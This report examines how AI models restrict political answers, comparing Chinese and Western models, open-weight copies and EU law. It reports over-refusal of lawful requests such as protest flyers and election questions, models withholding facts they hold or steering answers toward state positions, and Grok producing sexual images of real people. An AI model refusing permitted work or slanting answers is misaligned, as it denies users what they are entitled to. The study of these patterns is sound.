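Comparing prompts in Chinese and English cannot isolate the influence of their writers' politics, because the languages differ in many other ways. Ahmed and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing prompts in simplified characters, used in mainland China, with prompts in traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same sentence can be written in both scripts with identical wording and grammar.

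Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, including censored keywords and imprisoned dissidents, and repeated each request ten times in each script. As a control, they did the same with 491 ordinary nouns.

In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its answer in traditional characters described mass detention and genocide. The researchers also built a classifier to recognise text that resembles censored writing, trained mainly on a mainland encyclopedia and Chinese Wikipedia. It flagged significantly more simplified than traditional answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models. Llama also showed a significant difference on ordinary nouns, so the evidence is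 clear for only three of the seven models, GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. For the two Claude models, the classifier flagged many more answers in traditional characters.

The refusals don't fit the training-data explanation well. If mainland text taught models to refuse, they should refuse more often in simplified characters. But the seven models refused 7,850 requests in simplified characters and 9,835 in traditional ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the gap, and without it the totals are 5,185 and 5,443. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more in simplified characters. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so ordinary safety training that works unevenly across the two scripts may explain much of the difference. The paper treats a significant gap in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, which makes its finding that all seven models are affected look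 stronger than it is.

### What each explanation predicts

| | If training text is the main cause | If compliance is the main cause | Have researchers tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | All developers' models favour China more in Chinese | Chinese developers' models restrict answers in every language they serve | Yes. Slant fits the first prediction better, and refusals fit the second |
| Topic | Models repeat the official line where state text is plentiful and lack facts that censors removed | Models withhold answers on the risks that the rules list, even when they have the facts | Partly. Both explanations predict more restriction on politics |
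| Release date | Models change gradually as web text changes | Restrictions jump in Chinese models after August 2023, but not in foreign ones | Barely. Pan and Xu had one Chinese model from before the rules |
| Developer's country | Models trained on similar text answer alike | Chinese and foreign models differ even in the same language | Yes, but without holding the training text constant |
| Stage of training | The restriction is present before post-training | The restriction appears in post-training or in a service filter | Partly |

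The clearest evidence on language comes from Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, in English and in Chinese. These are the results for the 30 issues that concern China:

| Model | Wholly favourable, English | Wholly favourable, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
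|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

Writing in Chinese made all four models more favourable to China. GPT-4o-mini's share of wholly favourable texts rose by 16 points, nearly as much as DeepSeek's 19, so a large part of this effect doesn't depend on the developer being Chinese. Refusals rose clearly only in the two Chinese models. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that slant comes from training text and refusals from developers' choices. Pan and Xu's study also found that the developer's country affected refusals more than language did.

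Training data and deliberate compliance can both shape a model's answers at once. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that language and the developer's country act independently in models that answer questions about images. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions. That gap is hard to attribute to the language of the question, but training data may still explain part of it, because the two companies probably trained on different text.

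Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that removing an internal signal for political sensitivity made most of the tested models answer accurately. Those models already had the facts, so censored training text can't have been the only reason they withheld them.

Researchers could better separate the effects of training data from deliberate compliance by comparing topics that state media cover heavily, such as official anti-poverty campaigns, with topics they avoid, such as the Tiananmen killings. Training data alone should produce fluent official answers on the heavily covered topics and thin or mistaken answers on the avoided ones. If a model demonstrably has the facts about Tiananmen but openly refuses to discuss it, that would point to post-training or a filter.

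Training text might still cause refusals indirectly. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Thai law punishes insults to the king, and its developer has trained it to avoid illegal acts. The model may then refuse to write a protest flyer, even though Thailand never asked the developer for anything. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a pattern that could arise this way. Ten models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing governments that restrict speech, compared with 14% for governments that allow freer speech. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy in one refusal, though the Board warns that models' stated reasons are unreliable.

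The developer's choices matter even here. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, according to a Fortune article by Osmonbekov (2026) on how Chinese censorship influences American AI models. The two Gemini models come from the same company and probably share much of their training text, so differences in post-training are a more likely reason for the gap.

### When the law also governs the data

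Training data and compliance overlap as explanations, because a Chinese developer can comply by changing its data. The Interim Measures require lawful training data, and the national standard excludes sources with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, in which BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources".

A Chinese model may have no information about a particular protest because censors deleted the posts years before anyone built the model, because the developer dropped a website from the training data to meet the standard, or because the protest attracted little coverage. Only dropping the website is deliberate compliance by the developer, but a user would see the same empty answer in all three cases.

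American models are an imperfect comparison group for separating the effects of training data from those of deliberate compliance. They are also trained on a public web shaped by past censorship, but their developers don't have to select data under Chinese law. A gap between Chinese and American models therefore combines the effects of data selection, post-training and service filters. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons between countries.

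### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could separate the two causes by training four versions of one small model. Two versions would learn from a collection that includes Chinese state text, and two from the same collection with that text removed. Within each pair, one version would receive ordinary post-training, and the other would also learn to pass the refusal and content tests in the Chinese standard. Here is an invented set of results, showing how many of 100 political questions each version fails to answer in a balanced way:

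| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training for the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| State text removed | 10 | 40 |
| State text included | 25 | 60 |

In this example, state text alone adds 15 cases (25 − 10), and compliance training alone adds 30 (40 − 10). Together they add 50, five more than the sum of the separate effects, which would mean state text makes compliance training slightly more effective. The researchers would need to count refusals, deflections and state-line answers separately, because state text probably increases the last of these most. They would also need to train each version several times, in case a difference comes from chance.

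Waight and colleagues did part of this work by adding state text to a model with ordinary post-training, but they did not include compliance training or count refusals. Removing state text is harder than adding it, because a search for copied phrases will miss paraphrased official claims.

Such an experiment would show what each cause can do, but not what Chinese companies did. To find that out, researchers would need models from before and after a change in the rules, such as the national standard of November 2025, and a version of each model from before and after post-training. They would also need foreign models from the same dates for comparison, and records of which data each company removed and why. China's regulator can already require companies to explain the sources and labelling of their training data, but outside researchers can't.

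## Do the restrictions travel abroad with the model?

Anyone who copies a Chinese open-weight model also copies any political restrictions the developer trained into it, but not the filters around the developer's own service. Some companies outside China have removed most of the restrictions by training their copies further, while others have published models that still repeat Beijing's official positions.

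### What a download contains

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters without the service around them, so what happens to a restriction abroad depends on where it sits:

| Where the restriction sits | Developer's own app | Unmodified copy run elsewhere | Copy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service filter | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Developer's system prompt | Present | Absent | Absent |
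| Post-training | Present | Present | May survive, weaken or disappear |
| Gap in the training data | Present | Present | Present until new text supplies the facts |

A company that hosts a model can add its own filters and instructions, so the same model may give different answers on different hosts.

Chinese law does not appear to require restrictions in the copies that foreigners download. The Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that they contain no provision specifically about publishing a model's parameters. The restrictions probably reach foreigners because developers release much the same model they prepared for the home market. China's national standard makes this more likely because its content test applies to the model itself, without its filters.

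Such a model could reach many people abroad. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of its open-weight models in six months and over 300,000 models derived from them, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that 81% of 178 large Chinese models released in 2026 carried an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which let anyone modify the model. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model many times and a company may serve millions of people from one copy. Still, the restrictions do not seem to have deterred many developers, as the title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests.

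### One model, several routes

A filter can remove an answer that the model has already generated. The blocking mechanisms that Ablove and colleagues found on Chinese chat services are absent from the open-weight equivalents. When DeepSeek's website blocked a reply partway through, its server had, on average, already sent the browser a nearly full-length answer. A person running the same model privately would have kept that answer, though it was not necessarily frank, because a filter triggered by Xi Jinping's name can delete praise as well as criticism.

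Other evidence suggests that much of DeepSeek's suppression comes from the model itself. Qiu and colleagues audited its developer interface and found 84 restricted replies. A filter probably caused the 12 that were errors or empty, and the model probably caused the other 72, which left out material its reasoning had covered. If so, a private copy would keep about 86% of these restrictions. It would probably keep a smaller share of the restrictions on DeepSeek's website, which blocked requests far more often in tests by Ablove and colleagues, although those tests used different questions.

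Alibaba's Qwen also seems to have restrictions in both its open weights and its developer interface. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the Qwen3 models in May 2025 and found that the open-weight versions restricted many topics critical of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, less in English and only sometimes in Finnish. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max also returned many errors through the developer interface, which SpeechMap took as a sign of a further filter. Qwen-Max is a different model from the open-weight ones, so the comparison shows only roughly what the filter adds.

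More recent research on Qwen is consistent with this. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and described it as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". For a company that wants to adapt such a model, it matters whether the model lacks the facts or withholds them, because further training can bring out facts it already has, but missing facts have to come from new text. Frank's finding that most of the tested models already had the facts suggests that withholding is common.

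An earlier comparison suggested that Qwen was less restricted abroad. In 2024, Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared how Chinese models answered political questions on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and on platforms based in China. Qwen called mocking political leaders a fundamental right on Hugging Face, but on the Chinese platform it said this depended on the type of government. DeepSeek followed the official line in both places. However, Yu used only a few questions, and Qwen sometimes reversed its answer when asked again. When researchers gave Qwen models from the same period a longer list of provocative questions, the models refused many of them.

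A model keeps what its developer trained into it when it moves to a European host, as Mendès France's results for the version of GLM on Mistral's service show. But a host's instructions can change the model's answers. When Ozerov added a sentence telling each model which country it was deployed in, naming the United States generally made the answers less favourable to China. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software also tended to reduce both refusals and endorsements of official positions. A foreign product may therefore restrict less than an audit of the plain model suggests, even if its maker never tried to remove any restrictions.

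### Answers about other countries

Some Chinese models bring up China even when foreigners ask about somewhere else. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested this in April 2026 with 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cuisine to political opposition. It sent the questions to four Chinese models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models run by many hosts. It then repeated the test in Mandarin.

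Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had pushed out the country in the question. Asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi began with Australia but soon turned to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". These are the shares of answers on the ten most sensitive topics that scored 2 or 3:

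| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

The models mostly answered questions about food, geography and the economy normally. Topics such as human rights or political opposition often triggered the official phrases, and a country's relations with China made little difference.

Qwen looks the least affected on average but was the most affected on Taiwan. When CEIAS asked in English about each country's policy on Taiwan, 86% of Qwen's answers scored 2 or 3, compared with 42% of GLM's. One of Qwen's answers about Taiwanese food began with the statement that the island is an inalienable part of China. Outside China, all four rivals restrict answers about Taiwan considerably, but they differ widely in how much they restrict answers about other countries' politics.

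CEIAS thinks the diversions likely stem from China's AI regulation. But four models under the same rules behaved very differently, so the developers' choices must matter too. Training text may also explain part of the effect, especially for GLM, whose behavior changed so much with the language.

The study's findings apply more to what OpenRouter's customers receive than to what a downloaded copy would do. Some hosts may add their own instructions or run modified versions, and CEIAS warns that accessing the models in other ways can produce different answers. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language and relied on a single AI judge.

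### Products built on Chinese models

Further training for a foreign market removes political restrictions in some models and leaves them in others. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested 25 open-weight models, including four that Japanese companies had developed from Qwen. They asked the models 300 questions in simplified Chinese about subversion, national security and national unity, drawn from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published in 2024. They then searched the replies for phrases of refusal ("I cannot answer") or reservation ("as an AI language model").

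| Models | Replies with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| Nine Qwen models | 30% to 67%, average 54% |
| Japanese model A | 0% |
| Japanese model B | 0% |
| Japanese model C | 11% |
| Japanese model D | 36% |
| Four Llama models from Meta | 0% to 21%, average 6% |

Ito and Takaguchi compare the Japanese models' average refusal rate of 11.7% with 40.7% for all 17 Chinese models in the study. The Qwen models' average of 54% is a fairer baseline because the Japanese companies all started from Qwen. The Japanese average also doesn't describe any of the four models well, since two never refused and one refused more often than the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested.

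All four Japanese models had received further training on Japanese text, so this training alone can't explain why two lost the restrictions and two kept them. The companies disclosed too little for Ito and Takaguchi to identify the cause.

Counting refusals also understates how much of Qwen's political character survived. Model C answered a question about Taiwan's democracy movement by stating that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China". Ito and Takaguchi therefore also read individual replies, and confirmed that models A and B had lost much of that character.

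Japanese users may meet fewer restrictions than these figures suggest, because most of them will write in Japanese. Some of the test questions also asked for help with spreading false information, which a cautious model from any country might refuse. But Japanese users may not know they are using a Chinese model. Government-backed projects in Japan list some models derived from Chinese ones as "domestic base models".

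Newer products show a similar mixture. Ozerov found that some outside versions of Qwen were less favourable to China than the original but still sometimes repeated China's official positions.

A company can also train its own model on a Chinese model's answers, without copying the Chinese model's parameters. This method is called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American AI company, trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in such facilities.

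CTGT compared a DeepSeek teacher model with the student distilled from it on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. The teacher treated the two kinds of prompt very differently, but the student behaved like GPT-OSS, the open-weight OpenAI model it started from, according to CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

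The result covers one teacher model and one student model, and CTGT doesn't know why the restrictions failed to transfer. The company built the student for financial work, so the training material may have contained little about politics. CTGT also sells distilled models, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe, although it says the models it ships do not use Chinese ones.

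Distillation can carry restrictions over in other cases. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites work by Naseh and colleagues as evidence that R1's restrictions passed to the models DeepSeek itself distilled from it. "Based on a Chinese model" can therefore describe either a copy that inherited the original's restrictions or an American model that learned financial calculation from the original.

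### Versions with fewer restrictions

Companies outside China have also tried to remove the restrictions. The American search company Perplexity published a modified R1 in 2025, and Lin notes that several groups have reported versions of R1 that answer political questions while largely keeping their scores on other tests. Earlier, Willison (2024) reported a tester's finding that some third-party versions of Qwen 2 seemed free of its political restrictions.

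The most recent figures come from two companies that published modified Qwen models in October 2026. Interpretic AI asked the original Qwen3.8-27B and its modified version 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, taken from Pan and Xu's study. An AI judge classed 98 of the original's answers as censored (86.7%) and four of the modified version's (3.5%). Hirundo tested a Qwen model for programmers with 500 questions of its own and reported that the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% after modification. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication of either result by 1 November.

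Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but both companies benefit from reporting a low figure for the modified model. Each tested a model it had modified, and Hirundo sells evaluation and repair services to organisations that run open-weight models. Interpretic did not name its judge or say whether people had checked any of the verdicts. It also cautions that a substantive answer may be wrong. If the original model never learned about an event, the modified one may invent an account of it.

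Outside companies can also weaken protections most people would want to keep. Albergotti points out that if political restrictions are easy to strip from a model, so are its other safeguards, such as those against hacking.

### Exported or optional?

This evidence supports two views of open-weight models. One is that they export a state's rules. Qiu and colleagues warn that other products can inherit DeepSeek's restrictions without their users' knowledge, and Ito and Takaguchi describe a possible "ideological export". The other is that open weights make the rules optional. In Albergotti's article, the lawyer Jane Horvath calls the models "raw materials" and questions whether banning them makes sense.

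The first view is right about people who use a Chinese developer's own service abroad. They get both the model and its filter, and the filters Ablove and colleagues examined worked the same way in several countries. The view is also largely right about customers of a foreign company that runs an unmodified copy of the model. They avoid the Chinese filter, but they can't change the restrictions the developer trained into the model, and they are likely to encounter more of them if they write in Chinese.

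The second view fits companies and researchers who can test a model and retrain it. They can treat the restrictions as a defect and reduce them, though retraining costs money and risks wrong answers. But they need a reason to look first, and a company that builds a coding assistant is unlikely to ask it about Tiananmen. The Japanese models show that training for some other purpose may leave the restrictions in place. The company's customers then depend on a choice that others made, often without being able to see it.

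Even that company may have reason to test for political effects. Hirundo asked Qwen's programming model to write the same web service for different clients. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to the same article on Qwen. Hirundo tested only one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in an earlier small sample, and could not tell whether anyone had caused the gap on purpose.

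Whether people abroad can keep downloading new Chinese open-weight models depends partly on Beijing. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not decided how to balance openness against control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both open-source development and secure, controllable AI. The government could stop developers from publishing new models, but it has no practical way to recall copies already downloaded abroad.

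## What do European rules make models refuse?

European Union law doesn't list questions that a chatbot must refuse, and it has no equivalent of the question banks in China's national standard. It mainly requires the largest developers to assess serious risks and reduce them by methods they choose. The closest thing to a content rule is the ban on "nudification", which has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and a general-purpose chatbot can break it by lacking adequate safeguards.

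### The rules in force in December 2026

The two most important laws are the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and binds any company that places them on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the nudification ban to the AI Act and postponed some of the Act's other duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. The DSA regulates online services such as social networks and search engines.

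| Rule | Applies from | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibited practices, AI Act | 2 February 2025 | Slight |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Indirect, through risk mitigation |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Marking AI-generated output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | None |
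| Nudification ban, AI Act | 2 December 2026 | Direct |
| Duties for high-risk systems, AI Act | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Slight |
| DSA | February 2024, earlier for the largest services | Indirect, through illegal content and risk assessment |

ANSA's *AI Act bans come into force, EU guidelines for firms, states* (2025) describes the Act's eight original prohibitions. They mostly concern what organisations do with AI, such as scoring citizens' behaviour. Two of them, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, could affect a chatbot's replies. A companion chatbot that deceives a lonely teenager into spending money might break them, but its developer could comply by making the chatbot honest, without training it to refuse anything.

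The postponed duties cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They concern data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, so the delay probably has little effect on what chatbots refuse.

### Risk assessment and the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs to this group.

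The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The Code mentions training a model to refuse certain requests as one possible safeguard, along with filtering the training data, monitoring prompts and replies, and limiting who can use the model. Each company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, so one developer could train its model to refuse most advanced virology questions while another let its model answer them for verified laboratories. Both might satisfy the Code, but auditors using ordinary accounts would find quite different refusals.

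The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. The European Union's July regulation also says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies.

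Meta did not sign the Code, so its models offer a possible test. If the Code changed refusals, the signatories' models should have become more alike in what they refuse after July 2025, while Meta's should have moved less. No published audit has made this comparison. Any effect would also be hard to see, since American developers trained their models to refuse weapons and hacking requests well before the Code existed. In the *FalseReject* study, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in February 2025, already shared over half of their combined refusals.

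### Illegal content and the DSA

The DSA leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU laws and the national laws of the 27 member states, which differ. Holocaust denial, for instance, is a crime in Germany and France but not everywhere in the EU. A service that hosts users' material must act when it learns that something is illegal, but it has no general duty to monitor that material.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess how their services could spread illegal content, harm children or affect elections, and then reduce those risks. If they fail to, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

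These duties apply to a chatbot only if it is part of a covered service or counts as one itself. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA could cover Grok, xAI's chatbot, because the social network X had built it into its platform, but could not cover most standalone nudification apps. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported a separate ban partly because the DSA mainly addresses how such images spread, not how people make them.

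National criminal law can apply more directly to what a chatbot says. In November 2025, French prosecutors widened an investigation of X after Grok produced a post in French that denied the purpose of the gas chambers at Auschwitz. A developer that wants to avoid such cases has a reason to make its model reject Holocaust denial, but the model can do that by correcting the user instead of refusing to answer.

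### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users alter pictures with Grok. Many soon discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress her. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that this produced millions of sexualised images, mainly of women and girls. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, based on a sample, of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

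Several governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X that could lead to a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). The European Commission opened its own investigation under the DSA later in January. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November.

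X announced its main restrictions in mid-January, and their geographical reach varied:

| Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Only paying users can create or edit images through the Grok account on X | Worldwide |
| The Grok account will not edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing | Worldwide |
| Grok on X will not generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes | Only where such images are illegal |

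The third measure shows that a company can make the same product refuse in one country and comply in another. The first two measures did not vary by country, but they came after pressure from several continents at once, so they can't be attributed to European law.

The restrictions also left gaps. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that they did not cover users of Grok's built-in assistant. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website in June, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. It adds that SpaceX had told investors it faced more than €460 million in legal risks linked to Grok.

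The DSA has worked badly in this episode so far. X had already filed three annual risk reports, but Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had still not decided the case by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it.

The Grok episode is also evidence that competing models can refuse different requests under the same law. Child sexual abuse material was illegal throughout the EU long before Grok produced any, and other large developers had filters against such requests. xAI sold its image tools in the same market with much weaker filters. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

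### What the nudification ban forbids

The ban was a response to the Grok episode and older scandals over nudification apps. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, in November 2025, did not include it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version during the 2026 negotiations (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

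The final text covers two kinds of material. One is realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. A provider breaks the rule by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

1. The provider intends the system to produce such material.
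2. The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The second situation covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. Users and businesses break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

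The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including "refusal training", cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and images, restricting use and detecting abuse. A developer could comply with a model that openly refuses, a filter that blocks the finished picture, or a model that never learned to draw realistic nudity. The ban should therefore make companies more alike in what they withhold, while leaving them free to choose how.

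Companies may still copy one another's methods, because the European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. If most large developers adopt a better filter, a rival will find it harder to defend using an older one.

The ban also leaves out cartoonish bodies, people nobody could identify, medical uses, and pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis. The ban would usually not apply to a bikini picture of an adult, so X's January restrictions went further on this point. Such a picture might still break privacy law or a national criminal law.

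National authorities handle enforcement for most small apps, but the amended Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those built into very large platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would normally fall to the AI Office, although *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes enforcement as a task for national authorities. For AI on a large platform, officials are supposed to start with the platform's DSA risk assessment, but X's assessment left Grok out.

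### What developers changed

There is little sign that the ban made the leading developers refuse anything new. OpenAI and Google already blocked prompts for nude pictures of real people, although Köver notes that users can get round the blocks. Markéta Gregorová, one of the Parliament's negotiators, expected the cost to most providers to be minimal "since they already comply with the ban" (Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*). On this account, the ban made an existing industry practice law, and only companies that did not already follow it have to change.

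Those companies have been slow to respond. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading through their services, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

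Open-weight image models are harder to control. Köver explains that anyone who removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the altered system. The original developer must still take reasonable corrective measures, but the law takes account of how the developer released the model.

The ban also still lets companies export systems that the EU prohibits at home, as the digital rights network EDRi complains in *AI Omnibus analysis* (EDRi, 2026). A developer could install a filter only for European users, much as X did with its bikini restriction.

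### Election questions in 2024

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, some chatbots stopped answering questions about elections. That March, the Commission had published guidance under the DSA for very large platforms and search engines. It recommended labelling AI-generated content, warning users about possible errors and directing them to authoritative sources, but it did not call for chatbots to refuse questions. In May, the Commission ordered Microsoft to supply internal documents about the AI features in its Bing search engine.

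Google's Gemini directed users to Google Search, and Microsoft's Copilot often sent them to Bing. OpenAI had ChatGPT direct voters to the Parliament's official election site but did not add a similar block.

In 2024, the non-profit AI Forensics measured how reliably these restrictions worked. Gemini declined 98% of the group's election prompts and Copilot about half, while ChatGPT showed no extra election filter. Copilot declined about 90% of questions on the EU elections in English but only 28% in German. Gemini's restriction applied on its website but not in the developer interface.

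Three competitors with the same guidance thus adopted three different policies. European rules may not have prompted the refusals. Google had announced its restriction in December 2023, three months before the guidance, to prepare for the American elections, and later applied it in India. The companies also had a commercial reason to be careful. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found in 2023 that about a third of Bing Chat's answers on German and Swiss elections contained factual errors. Copilot's strictness in English suggests Microsoft designed its filter mainly for American voters.

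The caution has since eased, though unevenly. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Gemini was still declining many political questions, while OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models more willing to discuss politics. Before the Dutch election that October, the Dutch data protection authority asked four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, which party a voter should choose. The chatbots gave recommendations, and more than half the time their first choice was one of the same two parties. The authority urged developers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, a more direct call for refusal than anything in the Commission's guidance.

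No published audit has repeated the 2024 comparison in Europe with the current versions of these services. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost a quarter of the political questions in Waight and colleagues' updated study, so Google may still be unusually cautious. However, that study did not include questions about how to vote.

### Do the rules cause over-refusal?

Critics argue that European rules make companies withhold lawful material. The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee claimed in 2025 that the DSA in effect spreads European censorship worldwide. Most of its examples concerned social media posts, not chatbot replies. But the argument extends easily to chatbots, because large fines and a vague duty to reduce "systemic risk" could give developers a one-sided incentive to refuse, as China's penalties can.

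Even a narrow ban can have this effect, because filters make mistakes. Suppose an image generator receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are for prohibited images. Its filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 prohibited requests blocked

999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995 lawful requests blocked

About five out of six blocked requests would be lawful, such as those for swimwear designs or medical drawings. Consent makes the problem worse, because a general chatbot usually can't check whether the person in a photograph has agreed to a nude portrait. The easy solution is to refuse all requests for such portraits.

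Most European duties require a company to study, document and reduce risks, and refusing requests is only one way to reduce them. The nudification ban is also less strict about single mistakes than China's rules are, because one bad picture does not by itself put the provider of a general chatbot in breach. Compliance depends on whether the whole system had adequate safeguards, so a company gains very little by refusing one more doubtful request.

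European law also gives some weight to lawful expression. The DSA requires the largest services to assess harm to freedom of expression as well as the spread of illegal content. The European Union defends the nudification ban as a limited interference with that freedom, because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people. These provisions protect expression less than they appear to, because no European rule limits how often a model may refuse. China's standard includes a test that sets such a limit for questions models must answer.

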